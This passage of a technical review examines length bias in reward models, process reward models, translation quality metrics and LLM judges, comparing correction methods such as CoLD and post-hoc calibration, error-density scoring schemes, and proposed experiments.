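The first two terms equal (r − c) × s, so the estimator shrinks the distance between the score and c, although Zheng and colleagues describe the method as subtracting the effect of length. With c = 0.5 and s = 0.5, a good step with a score of 0.9 gets 0.2 and a poor one with a score of 0.3 gets −0.1, before the length penalty. Only that penalty, the last term, is a plain subtraction, and it assumes that the effect of length is linear. CoLD therefore combines a fixed form of correction with a learned one.

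In the full version, the evaluator and the estimator train together on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, two datasets of solutions with labelled steps. The loss penalises correlation between length and the evaluator's score, and encourages correlation between length and the estimator's output. A simpler version leaves an existing evaluator unchanged and trains only the estimator.

In the test, each evaluator picked one of 16 solutions to each problem, rating every solution by its worst step. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over the benchmarks MATH500 and GSM-Plus, for solutions by three language models.

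| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Muggle-Math-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation | 57.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Uniform average | 55.4% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Locally weighted regression | 54.3% | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| CoLD, evaluator unchanged | 60.1% | 49.2% | 45.5% |
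| CoLD, evaluator retrained | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |

(For locally weighted regression with Llama-3-70B, the paper prints an average of 47.2%, but its two scores of 39.0% and 69.6% average 54.3%.)

CoLD improved accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 points and chose solutions that were 21% to 41% shorter. The rise in accuracy matters more than the drop in length, because a corrected evaluator could have chosen short solutions that left out necessary steps. The overall figures do not show how CoLD did on problems where the correct solution was the longer one.

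Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), which Bu, Huo and colleagues proposed in 2025, did badly here, and the chosen solutions were longer than with no correction. ALBM separates the reward into quality and length and uses the prompt to decide how much length should count, so it treats a request for a detailed essay differently from a yes-or-no question. This is sensible for chat, but mathematics problems rarely indicate how long each step should be. The comparison shows that ALBM does not transfer well to reasoning steps, but it is little evidence about the method's value for chat.

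### Correcting scores without retraining

Developers would have little reason to retrain an evaluator if adjusting its finished scores worked as well. One such adjustment is Huang, Qiu and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which subtracts from each score the average reward at that response's length. A refined version estimates this average with a locally weighted regression, which fits a line through responses of nearby lengths and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Zhao and colleagues group this with methods that assume a linear effect, but each line covers only a small range of lengths, so together the lines can follow a curve. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models.

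The method depends on true quality being the same on average at every length. If long responses are better, subtracting the average reward for their length removes a correct difference in reward. FiMi-RM has the same problem, because its small network learns the average reward at each length from the same kind of data.

The failures in Zheng and colleagues' table may be an example. "Uniform average" and "locally weighted regression" appear to be the two versions of this calibration, and both lowered accuracy for all three language models on both benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Low scores for such steps would be correct, and calibration would raise them.

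Other evidence on whether retraining is necessary is mixed. CoLD with an unchanged evaluator achieved 60% to 90% of the full version's gain, although it still required training the estimator. It also improved three other process reward models by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model's internal representations instead of its scores. They use a probe, a simple model that finds the direction associated with length, and remove that component. This closed the gap between concise and padded correct answers in their mathematics test without reducing ordinary accuracy. They aim to remove the effect of length only among equally correct answers, so the evaluator can still prefer a longer answer when it is better.

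Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on the pairs with a shorter preferred response stayed at 24.8% when they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) on their counterfactual pairs. Accuracy rose to 49.3% when they updated the whole model.

Translation metrics are better suited to calibration than reward models are. Human error scores have a fixed zero and exist for texts of many lengths, so researchers could estimate a metric's average error at each length by subtracting the human score from the prediction, without assuming that quality is constant across lengths. When Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX on error density, they did not compare the retrained metric with the original metric corrected in this way. That comparison would have shown whether retraining offered anything that the correction could not.

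### Why the published results cannot be ranked

ODIN is the only method that several of these studies tested, and its results vary too much between them to rank methods across papers.

| Study and test | Uncorrected | ODIN | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, all HH test pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewritten pairs | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
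| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B base model, rewritten pairs | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, OpenLLaMA-3B, shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, win rate of the trained language model | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% |

ODIN helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on the model and the test. In each study, the researchers ran ODIN themselves and had more reason to tune their own method. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model than the original, which makes their comparison fairer in one respect, but they may not have found the best settings for it.

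The tests also measure different things. Removing length bias can lower accuracy on natural pairs such as those from HH. On pairs where the shorter response is always better, any shift towards brevity raises accuracy, even in an evaluator that cannot judge content. Cai and colleagues' rewritten pairs avoid both problems, but they depend on a language model to change the length without changing the quality. The newer studies mainly use plots to show how reward relates to length, so readers cannot compare correlations either.

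The methods are also hard to compare because they may correct for length to different degrees. In Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen, the length penalty lowered accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred response by only 1 point, compared with 7 for FiMi-RM, which suggests that they set the penalty low. A higher setting might have narrowed the accuracy gap between these pairs and those with a shorter preferred response as much as FiMi-RM did, with a larger or smaller loss of accuracy. Researchers could compare methods more fairly by varying the strength of each and plotting overall accuracy against this gap.

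A fair comparison would also use the same base model, preference data and number of training steps, tune each method equally, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Counterfactual and response-conditioned training need extra data, so the uncorrected model should receive the same number of extra ordinary pairs.

To include length normalisation in the comparison, researchers would have to train an evaluator that scores every token in two versions, one with summed rewards and one with averaged rewards. Comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of dividing by length. Applying FiMi-RM and post-hoc calibration to the summed version would show whether estimating the length effect works better than assuming it is proportional to length. All the evaluators should score the same three sets of pairs: natural pairs where people preferred the longer response, natural pairs where they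 preferred the shorter one, and matched paraphrases of equal quality.

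## What human ratings and evaluators in use show

When errors are scored by density, a mistake counts for less if there is more correct text around it. People who judged translations purely by density would accept twice as many errors in a text twice as long, while people who judged purely by the total would accept the same number at any length. Most studies of human ratings find results between these extremes, though at different points.

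Whether people judge a text by its total errors or its error density matters only if the text contains errors, since both are zero for a flawless text. Zhang and colleagues' concatenation test therefore measures length bias whichever way people judge.

### Overall scores and error counts

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, asked annotators to mark the minor and major errors in each translated segment and then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The study used 207 English segments, each with 13 German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. The table shows how the number of errors correlated with the overall score, before and after dividing by segment length.

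| Type of error | Number of errors | Number divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Major | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| Missing content | −0.45 | −0.31 |

Dividing by length weakened all three correlations. Major errors account for 27% of the variation in scores (the squared correlation) before division and 14% after it.

Kocmi and colleagues object to scoring texts of different lengths by their error totals. A segment with two major errors scores −10 under the usual weights, and repeating both the source and the translation would lower this to −20, although the translation would be no worse. Even so, their annotators' scores matched the totals better than they matched errors per unit of length.

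This evidence for totals is weaker than it looks. The annotators gave each score with their marked errors still on the screen, which may have encouraged them to count. Density also has more extreme values, because one error gives a density of 0.2 in a five-word segment but 0.02 in a fifty-word segment. A score between 0 and 100 can hardly fall ten times as far for the short segment, so the correlation for density would be weaker even if annotators forgave errors somewhat more in longer segments. A fairer test would predict the score from the number of errors and the segment length as separate terms.

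Longer segments also got slightly lower scores. The correlation with the overall score was −0.16 for source length and −0.06 for translation length. With only 207 different source segments, the true correlation for source length could be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.29. The correlation for translation length may be closer to zero because translations that leave out content are both short and bad.

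The number of errors marked depended far more on the annotators than on length. The professionals Kocmi and colleagues hired for an MQM comparison marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original WMT annotators had marked 3.37 on the same translations. Dividing error counts by length leaves this disagreement in the training target.

These results are evidence against using density as the final score, but they don't rule it out as a training target. Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted density by length before using it, and describe density as a training device, not a new definition of quality. The annotators' scores support this conversion to a total, but they cannot show whether a network learns more accurately from densities or from totals.

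### Errors per thousand words

Translation companies commonly report density. At Translated, an Italian company, reviewers mark errors in finished jobs, and the company calculates a score that Miccheli, Leban and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Translators' Reliability Assessment*, give as:

errors per thousand = 1000 × (minor errors + 2 × major errors) / words in the source

One scheme counts penalty points per 1,000 source words, so a 2,000-word document with four minor errors and one major error scores 3. Transius' *quality metrics*, a framework for translation in international institutions, uses the same measure, then matches the averages to overall quality levels. Because both divide by source length, a translator cannot improve the score by using more words.

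MQM itself began as a measure of density. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), its original version calculated the score as a direct proportion of errors to sample size. The version that Freitag and colleagues adapted for research on machine translation adds up the penalties without dividing. Some newer research has gone back to dividing. *LQM* uses this formula, with a minimum score of 0:

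score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / words in the translation)

A critical error carries 25 penalty points in this scheme. One such error reduces the score of a 25-word translation to 0, but a 500-word translation with the same error still scores 95. If the error is a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet, few readers would call the longer translation nearly perfect.

The data from Translated also bear on whether errors occur at a constant rate. Miccheli and colleagues collected over 74,000 reviewed jobs of 300 to 3,500 words, and reviewers had marked no minor or major errors in about 20% of them. This share fell with length, as expected, but remained noticeable even among the longest quarter of jobs, which had at least 2,028 words. If every translator made errors independently and at the same rate, and 20% of 1,000-word jobs had none, fewer than 2% of 2,500-word jobs would have none.

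Miccheli and colleagues suggest that some translators are skilled enough to produce perfect work and that some reviewers skip a segment by mistake. If the first is true, long flawless translations, which Zhang and colleagues found scarce in the WMT data, are common enough for companies to collect as training data. If the second is true, some of those examples are mislabelled.

### Tolerance that grows more slowly than length

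When reviewers judge by impression, the error rate they accept per thousand words seems to fall as samples get longer. *Beyond linearity* (Pantcheva, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,000 reviews at RWS, a translation company, in which reviewers recorded errors and rated their overall experience of the quality. An experience score of 80 corresponded to 15 penalty points, adjusted for length, in samples of under 500 words, but only 8 in samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words.

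Between samples of 400 and 3,000 words, total tolerance therefore rises fourfold while length rises 7.5-fold, so tolerance would grow roughly as length to the power 0.69. Dividing by length would make the longer sample look better than reviewers think it is, and not dividing would make it look worse.

Pantcheva does not explain the method for matching experience scores to penalties, which could affect the result. Because the density of a short text is weak evidence of its quality, the average density of short samples that scored 80 would be closer to the average for all short samples. If 80 is a better score than most, this alone would raise the figure for short samples.

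Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in samples of different lengths. They told the managers to use their professional judgment rather than calculate. The table shows one client's answers, where a page is 250 words.

| Pages | Words | Minor errors accepted | Errors accepted per 1,000 words |
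|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 750 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1,750 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 8 | 1.6 |

Up to five pages, this client's tolerance was exactly proportional to length. It then grew much more slowly, so that four times as much text earned only three more errors. Gladkoff and colleagues propose a logarithmic curve for the number of errors allowed in x words:

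E(x) = a × ln(1 + b × x)

Each client's own standards determine a and b, the parameters of the logarithmic curve. For a client who accepts two errors in 250 words and five in 1,000, a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288. The curve then allows about 8.4 errors in 3,000 words, whereas a fixed limit of five per thousand would allow 15. In one case, a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors passed a proportional limit but exceeded the logarithmic limit of 16, and human reviewers rejected it.

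For the client in the table, the logarithmic curve explains 94.5% of the variation in the answers, while a straight line through zero explains only 4.4%. Using density assumes a straight line through zero, so this is strong evidence against density for samples of up to twenty pages. It is much weaker evidence for a logarithm, because a straight line that need not pass through zero explains about 78%, and with seven answers from one client, many other curves would fit well.

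Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that three clients is a small sample and that they collected opinions instead of running a blind experiment. Telling managers not to calculate may also have hinted that the proportional answer was wrong.

Gladkoff and colleagues explain the curve partly by the Weber–Fechner law, which says that the more there is of something, the less people notice an increase in it. But if the fifteenth error bothers readers less than the first, they should become more tolerant as errors accumulate. Gladkoff and colleagues therefore add that many small errors together tire readers and erode their trust.

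Chance could also explain why people accept fewer errors per word in longer samples. Suppose a manager wants translators to make at most two errors per 1,000 words and allows two standard deviations for bad luck. If errors follow a Poisson distribution, the limit is 3 errors in 500 words and about 16 in 5,000, or 6 and 3.2 per 1,000 words. The accepted error rate falls by almost half, although the manager cares only about the translator's underlying rate. A pass/fail limit that curves with sample length therefore does not prove that people's perception of quality follows the same curve.

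Developers could still use the curve to build a training target between total penalty and penalty density, by dividing the penalty by E(x) instead of by x. With the limits above, nine penalty points would give a target of 1.8 for a 1,000-word text and 1.08 for a 3,000-word one. Gladkoff and colleagues suggest that their model could guide automatic evaluation but have not tested this. They also warn that such curves are unreliable below about 250 words, and most segments that translation metrics score are shorter than that.

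### What translation metrics have learned to predict

Evaluators learned targets divided by length well before Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX. From 2012, WMT ran a quality estimation task in which, as *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2020) describes, models predicted how much editing a translated sentence would need. The target was the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), for which *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017) gives the formula:

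HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the corrected translation

The baseline system for the 2017 task was trained to predict this ratio directly. The 2017 paper also reports an attempt to predict the four kinds of edit separately and calculate the ratio from them. A metric can therefore output a rate without being trained to predict one, just as Zhang and colleagues' metric was trained to predict a rate but output a total. Their comparison of a divided and an undivided target in the same metric seems to be new.

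An edit rate can differ sharply from people's opinion of a sentence. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset with both human ratings and edit rates, includes a translation in which "bars", meaning metal bars, became "pub". Raters scored it low because the mistake distorted the meaning, but its edit rate suggested a good translation because an editor had to replace only one word. The dataset also includes a sentence that raters liked but editors changed substantially. On average, both measures gave similar rankings of the language pairs by translation quality, but they differed considerably for individual sentences.

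Part of this gap comes from ignoring severity, which MQM penalties take into account. The survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) gives a quality estimation formula that weights minor, major and critical errors by 1, 5 and 10 and divides by length. The minus signs in the printed formula would reward serious errors and are presumably a misprint. Severity weights would make the "pub" error count five or ten times as much, but the error would still count less in a longer sentence.

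Google's MetricX used to cap its scores at 25, so a long translation with six major errors got the same worst possible score as one with ten. Juraska and colleagues removed the cap in MetricX-25 because they expected this to improve agreement with human scores on long segments. With reference translations, accuracy on individual English–German segments rose from 53.2% for MetricX-24 to 55.5%, while accuracy on whole systems fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. They also replaced the underlying language model and changed the training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing the cap.

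MetricX-25 can also predict two kinds of human score. A label in the input determines whether it predicts an MQM total or an overall score of the kind that Kocmi and colleagues collected. For the overall scores, the researchers trained it on older direct assessments. In their experiments with reference-based models, adding the overall scores to the training data left accuracy on English–German MQM segments unchanged at 54.7%.

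Researchers could study the effect of length without retraining MetricX-25. They could give it the same set of increasingly long passages twice, once with each label. If the predicted total got worse with length but the overall score stayed level, the kind of training target would be a likely cause of the length bias. If both got worse, dividing the target by length would probably not be enough to remove the bias.

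Some evaluators at the 2026 WMT campaign still add up errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) describe one such judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. It rates each error from 1 to 4 and subtracts the ratings from zero, so a segment with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 scores −6. Such totals are better suited to ranking systems on the same segments than to comparing a paragraph with a chapter.

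### Judges on long texts

Dividing by length could make matters worse for judges that overlook errors in long texts. Domhan and Zhu gave three commercial language models translations at three lengths, averaging 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error annotations per document when it assessed whole documents, and about 1,000 when it assessed the same documents in segments. If a judge finds ten errors in a document's segments but only four when it reads them together, the total already makes the whole document look too good. Dividing by length would understate the error rate by the same proportion and would not correct for the missed errors.

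Domhan and Zhu address this by showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time. This kept the number of errors the judge reported much steadier across lengths, particularly for GPT-4o, and largely prevented the loss of accuracy in ranking systems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of different lengths also worked. Unlike the sentence-by-sentence method, a fine-tuned judge can penalise a translation that leaves out a whole sentence.

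Outside translation, the effect of length on judges depends on the task. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human experts on six datasets, with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. They split each dataset by length into four equal groups and measured the accuracy of four strong judges in each group, without a scoring guide or reference answer.

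| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports with their original layout | Generally falls |
| SurGE | Scientific surveys | Generally falls |
| VerifyBench | Whether a long analysis reaches the right answer | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports as plain text | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | Does not fall; rises for some judges |
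| MA | Insight in medical reviews | No clear pattern |

The two sets of research reports have nearly the same median length, about 9,600 tokens, but show different patterns, so length alone cannot explain the patterns. Some of them may also be due to chance, because MA has only 180 comparisons, 45 in each group, and the sampling error for a group of 45 is about 15 percentage points either way.

Chen and colleagues sorted comparisons between two outputs into four groups by the average length of the pair. Differences in accuracy between these groups do not measure length bias. A judge that always chose the longer output could be equally accurate in all four groups, and a judge could become less accurate on long pairs without favouring the longer or shorter output.

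Two examples from Chen and colleagues suggest that judges can reward length rather than substance. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. One judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. In the other, an answer of about 14,000 tokens described the wrong streaming technology and got 8.85 from the judge and 5.37 from people. Chen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often judges do this.

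### Why people prefer longer answers

Preference data alone cannot show whether people like longer answers for their information or for their length. Experiments that change length separately from content are more useful. The volunteers who checked Cai and colleagues' rewritten pairs mostly agreed with the intended ranking, although the better answer was sometimes the shorter one. So when one answer is clearly better, people seem to judge mainly by content. Length might still influence them when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

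A more direct study would ask people to rate three versions of an answer: the original, one padded with repetition and filler, and one extended to the same length with useful facts. If people rated the padded version above the original, they would be rewarding length itself. The difference between their ratings of the two longer versions would show how much they value the added information.

### Separating length from difficulty and content

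Most studies of human ratings compare texts that differ in more than length. Long sentences often have more complicated grammar, so they may have scored lower in Kocmi and colleagues' data because they were harder to translate. The long samples at RWS may have come from different clients or kinds of document than the short ones. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, longer reports may answer broader questions. Researchers can adjust for the type of text or the translator only if someone recorded them, and they cannot separate the effect of length from that of something that always changes with it.

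An experiment could separate them by planting errors in clean translations, as Zhang and colleagues did to test metrics. Researchers would take a 1,000-word translation and use its first 250 words as the short version. They would then add minor errors of similar kinds:

| Version | Words | Errors | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 250 | 2 | 8 |
| Long, few errors | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
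| Long, many errors | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |

If people judge by the total number of errors, they should rate the short version the same as the long one with two errors. If they judge by error density, they should rate it the same as the long one with eight. If their tolerance for errors grows more slowly than length, their rating of the short version should fall between their ratings of the two long versions.

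Each rater should see only one version of each document and give an overall score without marking errors, so that comparing versions or counting errors doesn't affect the result. Researchers would need many documents, because 250 words of a contract and 250 words of a novel differ in ways that could hide the effect. They could then score the same texts with a metric trained on error totals and one trained on error density, and see which comes closer to the human scores.
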